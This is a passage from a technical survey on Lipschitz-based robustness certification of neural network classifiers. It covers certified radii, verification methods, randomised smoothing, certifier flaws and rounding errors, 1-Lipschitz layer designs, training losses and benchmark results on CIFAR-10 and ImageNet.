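Attacks give an upper bound on the share of robust inputs, because an input is not robust if an attack can change its classification. Tobler, Syeda and Murray (2025), in *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks (Extended Version)*, certified 95.74% of MNIST test images at radius 0.3, on a network trained for the purpose. Their attacks failed on only 1.72 percentage points more. The gap is wider on CIFAR-10. Murray (2026), in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, reports a network on which 46.1% of test images are certified at radius 0.141 and attacks succeed on at least 33.4%. The remaining 20.5% are undecided.

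### Constants that hold only near the input

A local constant is often much smaller than the global one, but it gives no information about inputs outside the ball on which it holds. Suppose the lead of y over its only rival is 0.8 at x and falls with slope 0.1 up to distance 0.5, then with slope 100. The constant on the ball of radius 0.5 around x is 0.1, and dividing the lead by it gives a radius of 0.8/0.1 = 8. This radius is far too large, since the lead reaches zero at distance 0.5075.

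If a Lipschitz constant holds only within distance r of x, the certified radius is the smaller of r and the margin ratio. In this example, this radius is 0.5, which is almost exact.

Hein and Andriushchenko's theorem also chooses the best r. Let L_yj(r) be the largest dual norm of the gradient of F_y − F_j on the ball of radius r around x. The prediction cannot change within a distance of

the largest value, over all r > 0, of min{ r, (F_y(x) − F_j(x)) / L_yj(r) for every j ≠ y }.

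The certified radius cannot exceed r, so a small r limits it directly, while a large r brings steeper regions into the ball and lowers the ratios. Suppose the input is one-dimensional and the lead after a move of t is 0.8 − t − t². The slope on the ball of radius r is at most 1 + 2r, so the theorem certifies the smaller of r and 0.8/(1 + 2r). Choosing r = 0.2 certifies 0.2, and r = 1 certifies 0.8/3 ≈ 0.27. The best choice is r ≈ 0.43, where the two terms are equal. The lead reaches zero at t ≈ 0.525. The certified radius is smaller than this because the theorem applies the steepest slope in the ball to the whole path, although the slope near the centre is only about 1.

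Hein and Andriushchenko tested kernel methods and networks with one hidden layer, and found local bounds up to 8 times smaller than the global ones. Their theorem requires continuous derivatives, which rules out ReLU. Weng and colleagues prove the same guarantee from Lipschitz continuity alone, so it covers ReLU networks too.

Similarly, the constant Lip(F; R) on a ball of radius R around the origin applies only while x + δ stays in that ball. Any δ shorter than R − ‖x‖ keeps it there. But if the ball contains every possible image, as the ball of radius 55.4 does for CIFAR-10, an attacker who must submit a valid image cannot leave it, so the margin ratio does not need to be capped at R − ‖x‖.

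### Converting between norms

For a vector δ with n coordinates,

‖δ‖∞ ≤ ‖δ‖₂ ≤ √n·‖δ‖∞.

A certified ℓ2 radius r covers every perturbation that changes each of the n coordinates by at most r/√n. For CIFAR-10, √n is 55.4, so a radius of 0.566 covers changes of up to 0.0102 per coordinate, or 2.6 steps on the 255-step scale of an 8-bit image. The standard radius of 36/255 covers only 0.65 of a step. Raising every colour value by one step, which nobody would notice, has Euclidean length 0.217 and is outside that radius. To cover the common ℓ∞ test of 8/255, an ℓ2 certificate needs a radius of 1.74, which requires a margin of 2.46 when the Lipschitz constant is 1.

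An ℓ∞ certificate of radius r is also an ℓ2 certificate of radius r, because the ℓ2 ball of radius r fits inside the ℓ∞ ball of radius r. For an ℓ∞ certificate of 8/255 ≈ 0.031, this ℓ2 radius is less than a quarter of the usual ℓ2 test radius. Converting from ℓ2 to ℓ∞ shrinks the radius more at higher resolution. For a colour image of 224 × 224 pixels, √n is 388, and an ℓ2 radius of 0.566 guarantees robustness only to changes of 0.37/255 per colour value.

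### Verification by solvers

A verifier takes a network, an input x and a distance ε, and tries to prove that every input within ε of x gets the same class. A complete verifier always determines whether this is true, but Brau and colleagues note that the problem is NP-complete for ReLU networks. Most verifiers for larger networks are incomplete, meaning they sometimes give no answer.

The most common incomplete method is linear bound propagation. It encloses each ReLU between two straight lines over the range its input can take, then combines the lines into one linear bound on the lead of y over j. The method works well for ℓ∞ changes, where each coordinate varies independently. In *SDP-CROWN*, Chiu, Chen and colleagues (2025) explain why it does badly for ℓ2 changes. To construct the lines, the method replaces the ℓ2 ball with the smallest box that contains it, and in n dimensions the corners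 of that box are √n times as far from the centre as the ball's surface.

For example, the largest value of ReLU(x₁) + … + ReLU(x₁₀₀) on the ball of radius ρ around the origin is 10ρ, reached when every coordinate is ρ/10. In the box around this ball, each coordinate ranges from −ρ to ρ, and the tightest line above ReLU on that range is (xᵢ + ρ)/2. Adding the 100 lines gives half the sum of the coordinates plus 50ρ, which is at most 55ρ on the ball. The Lipschitz constant of the sum is √100 = 10, so the Lipschitz bound is 10ρ, which is exact. SDP-CROWN keeps the slopes of the lines but computes the constant term for the ball itself, using a small semidefinite program with a closed-form solution. This lowers the constant from 50ρ to 5ρ, so its bound is also 10ρ.

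Chiu and colleagues compared these methods on a CIFAR-10 network with about 65,000 neurons, using ℓ2 changes:

| Method | Verified accuracy |
| --- | --- |
| α-CROWN (bound propagation) | 2.5% |
| β-CROWN (adds branch and bound) | 5.0% |
| BICCOS (adds cutting planes) | 6.0% |
| Product of layer norms | 47.5% |
| SDP-CROWN | 63.5% |

The first three took up to 289 seconds per image and SDP-CROWN took 73, while the product bound took almost no time. A product bound can do this well only on a network whose layers have small norms, and it would certify nothing for an ordinary ResNet. Even on this network, a method that analyses the ball around each image proved robustness for another 16% of the test set. Older semidefinite methods are also tight in ℓ2, but they become too slow beyond about 10,000 neurons.

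### Randomised smoothing as a Lipschitz bound

Randomised smoothing needs no bound on the network. The version described here adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every coordinate of x and returns the answer that an arbitrary base classifier gives most often. Let p_i(x) be the probability that the base classifier answers i on the noisy input. *Provably Robust Deep Learning via Adversarially Trained Smoothed Classifiers* (Salman, Yang and colleagues, 2019) proves that a transformed version of p_i is Lipschitz, however sharply the base classifier's output changes.

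The transformation is Φ⁻¹, the inverse of the standard normal distribution function Φ. It sends 0.5 to 0, 0.9 to 1.28 and 0.99 to 2.33. Let σ = 1, and let f be 1 where the base classifier answers i and 0 elsewhere. The slope of p_i in a direction u of length 1 is the average of f(x + X)·(X·u) over the noise X. Among all functions f with values between 0 and 1 and the same average p, this slope is largest when f equals 1 exactly where X·u is greatest, on one side of a flat boundary. This largest slope is φ(Φ⁻¹(p)), where φ is the bell curve, the derivative of Φ. By the chain rule, applying Φ⁻¹ divides the slope of p_i by φ(Φ⁻¹(p)), so the slope of Φ⁻¹(p_i) is at most 1.

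For general σ, the constant of Φ⁻¹(p_i(x)) is 1/σ. (*Feature-Space Smoothing* (2026) uses the same fact to certify the features that an encoder computes instead of its class scores.) The difference between two transformed scores has a constant of at most 2/σ, and dividing their lead by it gives the radius

(σ/2)·(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B)),

where A is the most probable class and B the runner-up. The factor is 2 and not √2 because the bound applies to each score separately, not to the whole vector of scores. With p_A = 0.9, p_B = 0.1 and σ = 0.5, the radius is 0.64.

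*Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (2019) first proved this radius, using a different argument. It also showed that p_A and p_B alone cannot certify a larger radius, because a linear base classifier can have the same two probabilities and change its smoothed prediction just beyond this one.

Applying Φ⁻¹ to p_i increases the certified radius. Without it, the Lipschitz constant of p_i is at most φ(0)/σ ≈ 0.40/σ, half the value that Salman and colleagues state in their first lemma. The radius in the example would then be 0.50 instead of 0.64, and it could not exceed 1.25σ even with a unanimous vote. With Φ⁻¹, the radius grows without limit as p_A approaches 1.

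In practice p_A is not known exactly, so the certificate uses a lower confidence limit on it, estimated from a finite number of runs. If all 1,000 runs agree, the limit at 99.9% confidence is 0.9931, and the largest possible radius is 2.46σ. If all 100,000 runs agree, the largest possible radius is 3.81σ. The guarantee applies to the smoothed classifier, not to the network inside it. Salman and colleagues certified 56% of ImageNet test images at a radius of 0.5 with an ordinary ResNet-50 as the base network.

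### Stable answers can be wrong

A certificate proves that the prediction stays the same near x, not that it is correct. A network that always predicts "cat" has an infinite certified radius at every input. The usual measure is therefore certified robust accuracy, the share of test inputs that the network classifies correctly with a certified radius of at least ε.

Murray certified a network that separates two kinds of event in HIGGS, a particle-physics dataset. Its accuracy was 71.9%, yet 82.9% of the 500,000 test inputs had a certificate at ε = 0.1. Since 62.7% were both certified and correct, about a fifth of all test inputs had a certified wrong answer.

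An input may also already be adversarial when it reaches the classifier. If an attacker changed an image's predicted class by perturbing it by at most ε, the perturbed image cannot have a certified radius above ε, because the original lies within that distance and is classified differently. A system that rejects every input without a certified radius above ε will therefore reject all such attacks, along with many harmless inputs.

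*Adversarial Detection for Pre-trained Classifiers via Lipschitz-Margin Analysis with Certification* develops this idea for existing networks, whose global bounds are too large to be useful. It instead estimates a local constant from nearby inputs. On a CIFAR-10 network, the detectors rejected every attack tested, but the estimates were large enough to prove the rejection for only 62–82% of them. If an estimate is too low, the certificate is false for that input and the error goes undetected. At ε = 0.5, one of the detectors also rejected 93.6% of clean images, or 32.2% after adversarial training, in which the network learns from attacked images.

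### Errors in a certifier

The theorem assumes real-number arithmetic and a correct upper bound on L, but the program that users rely on may not meet these assumptions. Tobler and colleagues found three ways to make a reference certifier issue false certificates. Klas Leino and coworkers had released that certifier with a method for training robust networks.

The first flaw was in power iteration, which rescales a vector to length 1 in each round. To avoid dividing by zero, the program divided by the vector's length plus a small number. When the weights are tiny, this number is large compared with the length, so the rescaled vector is too short and the estimated norm is too low. Tobler and colleagues trained an ordinary MNIST network, then repeatedly halved the weights of the second-to-last layer and doubled those of the last. The network's function and the true product of its norms stayed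 essentially the same, but the computed constant fell sharply. The certifier reported a certified robust accuracy of 98.42% at ε = 1.58. Tobler and colleagues found adversarial examples within that distance for 8,682 of the images it had certified.

The second flaw was in the margin check, which certified any output whose scores were all equal, even though such an output has margin zero and should not be certified at any radius. Gradient descent on the input found images whose scores were all zero for each of the MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10 networks tested. The third flaw came from rounding. In a network with weights near 10⁻³⁸, the smallest that the number format handles at full precision, the program computed a Lipschitz constant of exactly 0 and certified everything.

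Tobler and colleagues replaced the program with one in Dafny, a programming language whose tools check a mathematical proof of the code. The new program uses exact fractions and bounds each spectral norm from above by Gram iteration. On the same MNIST network at ε = 0.3, it certified 95.74% of test images, compared with 95.76% for the old program. Computing the norms took 17 minutes for the MNIST network and 19 hours for the CIFAR-10 one, after which each check takes about 8 milliseconds. The new program handles only fully connected ReLU networks without biases.

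### Rounding inside the network

Even when the certifier uses exact arithmetic, the network itself runs in floating point. Rounding can make its outputs for two almost identical inputs differ by a fixed amount, so the function the computer evaluates is not Lipschitz. Murray tested whether the slack in the verified certifier's Lipschitz bounds absorbs these errors, and found counterexamples for all three of the certifier's networks, though only at radii between about 4 × 10⁻⁸ and 2 × 10⁻⁶. A search over ordinary 8-bit images at the standard radii found no counterexamples.

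An attacker who controls the weights can do much more damage. Murray added a bias of one million to every unit in the last hidden layer of the MNIST network and gave the output layer biases that cancel the effect. In exact arithmetic almost nothing changes, and the certifier's Lipschitz bound does not depend on biases. In 32-bit floating point, however, neighbouring numbers near one million are 1/16 apart, and the output biases cancel the large values but not their rounding errors.

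The altered network kept an accuracy of 98.33%, and the certifier accepted 9,549 of the 10,000 test images as robust at ε = 0.3. For 24 of these, Murray found another image within that distance that the network classified differently. The same change to the Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10 networks produced 204 and 370 false certificates. The search could have missed cases, so the true numbers may be higher.

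Murray's repair keeps the Lipschitz constant of the exact network and bounds the rounding errors separately. Let m be the computed lead of y over j at x, let E₁ bound the rounding error in that lead at x, and let E₂ bound it at every input within ε. The certificate requires, for every j,

m − L_yj·ε − E₁ − E₂ > 0.

The proof first bounds the difference between the computed and exact leads at x by E₁. It then uses the Lipschitz bound to relate the exact lead at x to the exact lead at any nearby input, and bounds the difference between the exact and computed leads there by E₂. Both error terms depend on how large the signals inside the network can be. Murray bounds the signals with the layerwise recursion from the section on output size, starting from ‖x‖ + ε. Running the network at 64-bit precision before deployment and measuring the actual signals gives smaller error terms that are still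 valid.

The repaired certifier rejected every false certificate that the searches had found. The table shows the share of test inputs it certified.

| Dataset | ε | Exact arithmetic assumed | Rounding included | Rounding included, with measurements |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MNIST | 0.3 | 95.74% | 95.50% | 95.65% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 0.25 | 83.65% | 82.16% | 82.98% |
| EMNIST (62 characters) | 0.3 | 86.17% | 85.01% | 85.66% |
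| HIGGS | 0.1 | 82.88% | 76.76% | 81.62% |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.141 | 46.12% | 18.90% | 32.95% |

CIFAR-10 loses the most because its inputs have large norms relative to ε. The rounding terms grow with the starting radius ‖x‖ + ε, while the Lipschitz term grows with ε. The starting radius is about 207 times ε for CIFAR-10, but only 35 times ε for the EMNIST network, which has the same hidden layers. At 16-bit precision, the error terms are so large that the method certifies no inputs.

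Murray also replaced most of the exact fractions in the norm computation with 64-bit arithmetic and a proved error bound, which cut the time for the CIFAR-10 network from tens of hours to 19.5 seconds. The proof assistant Rocq has checked the theory, but the certifier is an ordinary Python program whose code has not been proved correct.

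## Training networks to have a small known Lipschitz constant

Dividing a network's scores by its Lipschitz bound gives a network with constant at most 1, but the margins shrink by the same factor, so the certified radii stay the same. To enlarge the radii, training has to raise the margins while keeping the constant small. The usual way to limit the constant is to make every layer 1-Lipschitz, so that the product bound for the whole network is at most 1.

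Spectral norms of at most 1 are enough for the certificate, but they can make the network's output change too little with its input. If 30 layers each shrink some direction to 0.9 of its length, the network's slope in that direction is 0.9³⁰ ≈ 0.04, so the margins can hardly grow. Training also slows down, because backpropagation multiplies the gradient by the transposes of the same matrices. Orthogonal matrices, which satisfy WᵀW = I and have all singular values equal to 1, avoid both problems, and their products are also orthogonal. *LipSSD* (2026), which builds an object detector from 1-Lipschitz layers, keeps all the singular values close to 1 for this reason.

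### Penalties

Parseval networks, which Moustapha Cisse and coworkers introduced in 2017, add a penalty for each weight matrix to the training loss:

(β/2)·‖WᵀW − I‖_F²,

where F marks the Frobenius norm. As Brau and colleagues show, a gradient step on this penalty alone, with the right step size, replaces W with W(I + ½(I − WᵀW)). A singular value a becomes a(3 − a²)/2, so 0.5 turns into 0.69, then 0.87, 0.975 and 0.999.

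During training, the classification loss keeps moving the weights away from orthogonality, so they end up only approximately orthogonal. A valid certificate therefore has to use the product of the layers' actual norms. Kuang and colleagues' penalty on the product of the norms also requires computing the final bound. Gouk and colleagues replace the penalty with a hard limit, which they enforce with projected gradient steps. After an ordinary update, the algorithm moves any weights that exceed the limit back within it.

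### Layers that satisfy the limit by construction

In a parameterisation, the optimiser updates an unconstrained matrix V, and the layer applies a matrix computed from V that always has norm at most 1. In the table, A denotes V − Vᵀ, which is skew-symmetric (Aᵀ = −A).

| Method | Matrix the layer applies | Singular values |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Spectral normalisation | V/‖V‖ | largest is 1 |
| Cayley transform | (I − A)(I + A)⁻¹ | all 1 |
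| Skew-exponential | exp(A) = I + A + A²/2 + … | all 1 |
| Almost-orthogonal layer (AOL) | V·D^{−1/2}, with D as below | at most 1 |
| Block reflector | I − 2V(VᵀV)⁻¹Vᵀ | all 1 |

Spectral normalisation turns diag(10, 1) into diag(1, 0.1), so it can produce a map that barely changes along some directions. The Cayley transform and the matrix exponential produce rotations. If A has rows (0, −1) and (1, 0), the Cayley transform gives a rotation by 90° and the exponential gives a rotation by one radian, about 57°. The exponential is orthogonal because its transpose, exp(−A), is also its inverse.

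Prach and Lampert (2022), in *Almost-Orthogonal Layers for Efficient General-Purpose Lipschitz Networks*, avoid inverses and series by rescaling each column of V. D is the diagonal matrix whose entry D_ii is the sum of the absolute values in row i of VᵀV. For any vector y, the inequality 2|y_i y_j| ≤ y_i² + y_j² gives

‖Vy‖² ≤ the sum over i and j of |(VᵀV)_ij|·|y_i|·|y_j| ≤ the sum over i of D_ii·y_i².

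Setting y = D^{−1/2}x turns the right-hand side into ‖x‖², so the layer is 1-Lipschitz. Rescaling diag(10, 1) this way gives the identity. If the columns aren't orthogonal, the rescaled matrix shortens some vectors. For example, the columns (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8) give a rescaled matrix with singular values 1 and 0.5. Prach and Lampert find that training makes the matrices nearly orthogonal.

In *A Unified Algebraic Perspective on Lipschitz Neural Networks*, Araujo, Havens and colleagues (2023) derive several of these layers from one condition. If T is a diagonal matrix with positive entries and T − VᵀV has no negative eigenvalue, then V·T^{−1/2} has norm at most 1. Spectral normalisation is the case T = ‖V‖²·I, and AOL is the case T = D. They also prove that, among the choices of T for which the condition can be verified from row sums alone, D brings the layer closest to an orthogonal matrix.

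A block reflector splits each vector into a part in the column space of V and a part perpendicular to it, then reverses the first part. With V = (1, 1)ᵀ, it sends (1, 1) to (−1, −1) and leaves (1, −1) unchanged. V must have fewer columns than rows, because a square invertible V always gives −I. *Enhancing Certified Robustness via Block Reflector Orthogonal Layers and Logit Annealing Loss* (Lai, Huang and colleagues, 2025) uses these reflectors to build a network called BRONet. One reflector cannot represent every orthogonal matrix, since it is always symmetric, but it needs no iterative approximation. Convolutions based on the exponential cut off an infinite series, so their norm can exceed 1. Another method, LOT, computes a matrix square root by Newton's method, and Lai and colleagues found that it lost orthogonality when training began from a standard random initialisation.

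Orthogonal convolutions are harder to construct than orthogonal dense layers, because making the filter orthogonal does not make the convolution orthogonal. Block reflectors and the Cayley transform use the Fourier transform, which turns a convolution with wrap-around edges into a separate matrix for each frequency. Each matrix acts on the channels, and if all of them are orthogonal, so is the convolution. The network then has to compute Fourier transforms in every such layer, even after training. AOL rescales an ordinary small filter instead, so it does not need these transforms.

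### Moving along the orthogonal matrices

The third approach starts with orthogonal weights and uses an optimiser that keeps them orthogonal. Let G be the gradient of the loss with respect to an orthogonal W. An ordinary step W − ηG would break orthogonality. The optimiser instead computes the skew-symmetric matrix A = ½(WᵀG − GᵀW) and updates

W to W·exp(−ηA).

Both factors are orthogonal, so their product is too. *LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026) makes this fast enough for networks with billions of parameters. Each update is small, so two to four terms of the exponential series after the identity are usually enough. The largest update that LipNeXt computes with only two terms can lengthen a vector by about two parts in ten million. Ten thousand such updates could add 0.2%, so the algorithm replaces each matrix with the nearest orthogonal one at the end of every epoch (one pass through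 the training data).

LipNeXt trains in bfloat16, a 16-bit number format with two to three significant digits. Brau and colleagues point out that LipNeXt's certificates therefore depend on the arithmetic of the whole pipeline. A cautious certifier would measure the norms of the final matrices instead of assuming they are exactly 1. It would also allow for rounding errors when the network runs, as Murray's method does.

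Brau and colleagues know of no update of this kind for convolution filters. LipNeXt replaces convolutions with one-pixel shifts of some of the channels. Each block multiplies the channels by an orthogonal matrix R, shifts a sixteenth of them in each of four directions, and multiplies by Rᵀ. It then applies a second orthogonal matrix and an activation. Without the shifts, certified robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 at radius 36/255 falls from 73.2% to 53.6%, because the blocks cannot combine information from different places. Shifting every channel also lowers it, to 67.4%.

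Hu, Hu and Fredrikson justify the shifts with a theorem that a filter acting on one channel with wrap-around edges preserves distances only if it has a single nonzero entry, equal to 1 or −1. This is false for very small images, since the filter (2/3, 2/3, −1/3) also preserves distances on a ring of three pixels. The theorem holds when the image is at least twice as wide as the filter. A single bright pixel produces a copy of the filter, and a linear map that preserves distances must send different pixels to perpendicular outputs. If the filter has two or more nonzero entries, two of these copies can both be nonzero at exactly one pixel, so their inner product is nonzero.

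### A residual layer with constant 1

The general bound for a residual block x + g(x) is 1 + Lip(g), which exceeds 1 unless g is constant. The convex potential layer, by Laurent Meunier and coworkers, has constant at most 1 because its branch uses the same matrix twice:

h(x) = x − (2/‖W‖²)·Wᵀσ(Wx + b).

Suppose that σ has slope between 0 and 1, as ReLU, tanh and the sigmoid do. Wherever the Jacobian exists, it is

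J = I − (2/‖W‖²)·WᵀGW,

where G is the diagonal matrix of the slopes g_i. For every vector v,

0 ≤ vᵀWᵀGWv = the sum over i of g_i·(Wv)_i² ≤ ‖Wv‖² ≤ ‖W‖²·‖v‖².

The eigenvalues of WᵀGW/‖W‖² therefore lie between 0 and 1, and those of J between −1 and 1. J is symmetric, so its norm is the largest absolute value of its eigenvalues, which is at most 1. The Lipschitz constant of h is the supremum of this norm, so h is 1-Lipschitz.

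For a single unit with W = 1 and b = 0, the ReLU version is x − 2·ReLU(x) = −|x|, which has Lipschitz constant 1, while the general bound gives 1 + 2 = 3. Replacing ReLU with the absolute value, which violates the condition on σ, gives x − 2|x|, whose slope is 3 for negative x.

Araujo and colleagues generalise the layer by replacing ‖W‖² with a diagonal matrix, as in AOL. They call the result an SDP-based Lipschitz layer (SLL).

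1-Lipschitz layers can still flatten a network if their true constants are below 1. *Certified Robustness via Dynamic Margin Maximization and Improved Lipschitz Regularization* (Fazlyab, Entesari and colleagues, 2023) allows each residual layer its own limit and then computes a tighter bound on the network's Lipschitz constant. Like the Combettes–Pesquet bound, the method splits ReLU into half the identity and a remainder with constant ½. For x − 2·ReLU(x), the identity parts cancel, and the remainder gives the exact Lipschitz constant, 2·½ = 1.

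### Activations that preserve length

ReLU has Lipschitz constant 1, but it zeroes the gradient through every inactive unit. If each layer loses half of the gradient's squared length, ten layers shrink its length by a factor of 32. A ReLU network limited to a product bound of 1 can therefore have a true constant far below 1. For example, the network ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x) = |x| has a product bound of 2 but a true constant of 1. Scaling its weights to bring the bound down to 1 gives |x|/2, which halves every margin.

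Most 1-Lipschitz networks instead use MaxMin, which sorts the hidden values in pairs, so that (1, 3) becomes (3, 1). MaxMin is the simplest case of GroupSort, which Cem Anil and coworkers introduced in 2019 and which can also sort larger groups. When the values in each pair differ, MaxMin's Jacobian is a permutation matrix, so it preserves the length of every gradient passed back through it.

The absolute value also preserves gradient length, because its slope is 1 or −1. LipNeXt applies it to a fraction β of the coordinates and leaves the rest unchanged. With β = ½, this is MaxMin in rotated coordinates. For example, the pair (1, 3) has difference −2 and sum 4. Taking the absolute value of the difference gives 2 and 4, which are the difference and sum of (3, 1), MaxMin's output for that pair. The trained orthogonal matrices around the activation can include this rotation, so the choice between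 the two activations makes little difference. On CIFAR-10 at radius 36/255, certified robust accuracy is 72.7% with MaxMin, 72.9% with β = ½ and 73.2% with β = ¾.

### Losses that create margin

With L as the bound on the constant, certifying radius ε takes a margin M of √2·L·ε. The hinge loss penalises any shortfall:

max(0, √2·L·ε − M).

Once a training image has the required margin, its loss is zero and it no longer affects the weights.

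The offset cross-entropy is a smooth version. It subtracts an offset m, typically √2·L·ε, from the correct class's score, divides all scores by a temperature t, applies the usual cross-entropy and multiplies the result by t. For two classes this equals

t·ln(1 + e^{(m − M)/t}),

which approaches the hinge loss as t goes to 0. A higher temperature keeps increasing margins that are already sufficient. With m = 0.2 and M = 0.6, extra margin lowers the loss at a rate of 0.0003 when t = 0.05, but 0.40 when t = 1. Brau and colleagues report that higher temperatures improve certified robust accuracy at large radii and reduce ordinary accuracy.

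GloRo, the training method that Klas Leino and coworkers released with the certifier described in the previous section, adds an artificial class. Its score is the second-highest original class score plus √2·L·ε, so it has the highest score exactly when the certificate fails. For example, if the top two original scores are 0.9 and 0.5 and ε = 36/255, the artificial class scores about 0.7 when L = 1, and the prediction is certified. When L = 3, it scores about 1.1, and the certificate fails. Training applies ordinary cross-entropy to all the classes, including the artificial one. Because the loss depends on the bound L, gradient descent can reduce it by lowering L or raising the margin, and the layers need no other constraint.

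EMMA, a later loss from the same line of work, adjusts the score of each wrong class separately for each image, rather than using a single offset for all wrong classes. It requires the full radius against the classes that are close to the correct one.

Lai and colleagues argue that a network with a small Lipschitz constant cannot give every image a large margin, so a loss should not keep increasing margins that are already large. Their logit annealing loss multiplies an offset cross-entropy by (1 − p)⁵, where p is the probability of the correct class after the offset. This factor falls from 0.59 at p = 0.1 to 0.03 at p = 0.5 and 0.00001 at p = 0.9. On CIFAR-100, the median certified radius was 0.258 with plain cross-entropy, 0.275 with an added term that rewards every increase in margin, and 0.284 with logit annealing.

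Fazlyab, Entesari and colleagues instead train the network directly for a larger certified radius, which they compute with a separate Lipschitz bound for each pair of classes. The pair whose score difference limits the radius then affects training most.

### Results on CIFAR-10

The table gives certified robust accuracy at three Euclidean radii. LiResNet is a residual network trained with GloRo's method or EMMA. For some rows, the training data also includes images from a generative model.

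| Network | Parameters | Generated images | Clean accuracy | 36/255 | 72/255 | 108/255 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AOL | 136 million | no | 71.6% | 64.0% | 56.4% | 49.0% |
| LiResNet | 83 million | no | 81.0% | 69.8% | 56.3% | 42.9% |
| BRONet | 68 million | no | 81.6% | 70.6% | 57.2% | 42.5% |
| LipNeXt | 64 million | no | 81.5% | 71.2% | 59.2% | 45.9% |
| LipNeXt | 256 million | no | 85.0% | 73.2% | 58.8% | 43.3% |
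| BRONet | 68 million | yes | 87.2% | 78.3% | 67.4% | 54.5% |
| LipNeXt | 256 million | yes | 88.2% | 79.2% | 68.0% | 54.9% |
| LipNeXt | 512 million | yes | 92.7% | 81.7% | 68.6% | 55.8% |

Without generated images, AOL leads at 108/255, even though its clean accuracy is about ten points lower than most other methods'. SLL originally held this lead with 51.3%, but Araujo and colleagues later found an error in their software, and the corrected figure is 47.1%.

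AOL's lead probably comes from a training setup that favours large radii, not from the layer itself. *A Recipe for Improved Certifiable Robustness* (Hu, Leino and colleagues, 2023) compared seven methods for dense layers inside one network, with the same loss and data. AOL certified 50.0% at radius 108/255, the lowest of the seven, and the best method reached 53.6%. The comparison changed only the dense layers, so it does not show whether the same holds for convolutions.

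Lai and colleagues ran a similar test on convolutions, using generated images. At a perturbation radius of 36/255, certified robust accuracy ranged from 76.4% for LOT to 78.3% for block reflectors, while ordinary convolutions with a penalty reached 78.1%. The differences partly reflect memory use, since the available hardware could fit twelve layers with block reflectors, six with the Cayley transform and two with LOT.

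Sandwich layers did worse than orthogonal ones in the CIFAR-10 comparison of dense layers, but the ranking can change on other tasks. *Learning Robust Control Lyapunov Functions through Lipschitz Neural Networks* (2026) uses 1-Lipschitz networks to prove that a controller keeps a machine within a safe set of states. For an inverted pendulum, the proved set covered 73.8% of all states with Sandwich layers, 61.3% with orthogonal layers and 59.5% with spectral normalisation. For a pole balanced on a moving cart, it covered between 5.3% and 5.4% with all three methods.

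### ImageNet and randomised smoothing

*Unlocking Deterministic Robustness Certification on ImageNet* (2023) introduced LiResNet and reported the first robust accuracy on ImageNet certified without sampling. Each residual block computes the linear map x + Wx before its activation. The Lipschitz constant of this map is exactly ‖I + W‖, which can be well below the general bound 1 + ‖W‖.

In the next table, each pair gives clean accuracy and then certified robust accuracy. LipNeXt uses a separately trained network for each radius.

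| Network | Parameters | Generated images | ε = 36/255 | ε = 1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| LiResNet | 51 million | no | 45.6%, 35.0% | 18.8%, 14.2% |
| BRONet | 86 million | no | 49.3%, 37.6% | – |
| BRONet | 86 million | yes | 52.3%, 40.7% | – |
| LipNeXt | 1 billion | no | 55.9%, 40.3% | 40.2%, 21.1% |
| LipNeXt | 2 billion | no | 57.0%, 41.2% | 41.0%, 22.4% |

At radius 36/255, the largest LipNeXt has a certified accuracy only half a point higher than that of BRONet trained with generated images, despite having about 23 times as many parameters. The improvement at ε = 1 is much larger, but training for that radius lowers LipNeXt's clean accuracy by 16 points. Both radii are small for images of this size. Even a change of length 1, spread evenly over 224 × 224 pixels, alters each colour value by only about two thirds of an 8-bit step.

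Randomised smoothing still certifies more on ImageNet. Salman and colleagues' smoothed ResNet-50 reached 56% certified accuracy at radius 0.5, three and a half times the radius at which LipNeXt reached 41.2%.

The gap is smaller on CIFAR-10. Hu, Leino and colleagues compared their improved LiResNet with smoothing methods published up to 2022. At radius 0.25, the best smoothing method certified 79.3% and LiResNet 69.5%. At radius 1, they certified 39.8% and 35.1%, respectively.

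A 1-Lipschitz network gives its certificate for an image after one run, while smoothing needs thousands of runs per image, so researchers usually test smoothing on 1% or 2% of the ImageNet validation set.

### What width, depth and data buy

Earlier Lipschitz networks gained little from extra layers. Hu, Leino and colleagues report that LiResNet improved little beyond about a dozen blocks, even though it still could not fit the CIFAR-10 training set at that depth. Adding eight large dense layers raised certified robust accuracy at 36/255 from 70.0% to 73.4%, while adding sixteen raised it to only 73.7%. Making the dense layers orthogonal and giving them residual connections raised the version with eight dense layers to 75.6%, and better generated images raised it to 78.1%.

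Hu, Hu and Fredrikson tested scaling on 400 ImageNet classes at ε = 1. With 32 layers, certified robust accuracy was 22.9% at width 1,024, 26.2% at 2,048 and 30.0% at 4,096. Each doubling of the width quadrupled the number of parameters and raised accuracy by between three and four percentage points.

Depth helped less. At width 2,048, going from 8 layers to 32 raised certified robust accuracy from 22.4% to 26.2%. The gain from 32 to 128 layers is uncertain because *LipNeXt* reports two results for the 128-layer network, 26.8% in one table and 28.9% in another. Both are below the 30.0% of a wider 32-layer network that also has one billion parameters, which was the best shape at that size.

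On CIFAR-10, the amount of training data limits the gain from larger networks. Without generated images, quadrupling LipNeXt's parameter count raised certified robust accuracy by two points at radius 36/255 but lowered it by 2.6 points at 108/255. Hu, Hu and Fredrikson attribute such losses to overfitting. Generated images help most at large radii, adding 7.7 points to BRONet's certified robust accuracy at 36/255 and 12 points at 108/255.

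The mix of real and generated images also matters. In Hu, Leino and colleagues' CIFAR-10 experiments, training on real images alone gave 69.2% at 36/255, generated images alone 75.4%, and three generated images for every real one 78.1%. They suggest that generated images help because they are easier to classify. A network with a small Lipschitz constant uses much of its limited capacity on outliers and images near the boundary, so easier images leave more capacity for a robust boundary elsewhere.

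The generator learned only from the CIFAR-10 training set, but the classifier that filtered out the least convincing fifth of its images was pretrained on 940 million other images. Some of the gain may therefore come from outside data. On CIFAR-10, filtering raised the result only slightly, from 76.1% to 76.5%, when half of the images were generated.

According to Brau and colleagues, Prach and Lampert later found that each doubling of the CIFAR-10 training set adds about 5% to certified robust accuracy.

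## Lipschitz and norm bounds in generalisation theory

A network usually makes more errors on new data than on its training data. This difference is called the generalisation gap, and it is why more training images help. A generalisation bound is an upper limit on the gap that can be computed without new data.

### What a generalisation bound states

Suppose N training examples come independently from one distribution. A typical bound states that, with probability at least 1 − δ over the draw of the examples, every network in some class satisfies

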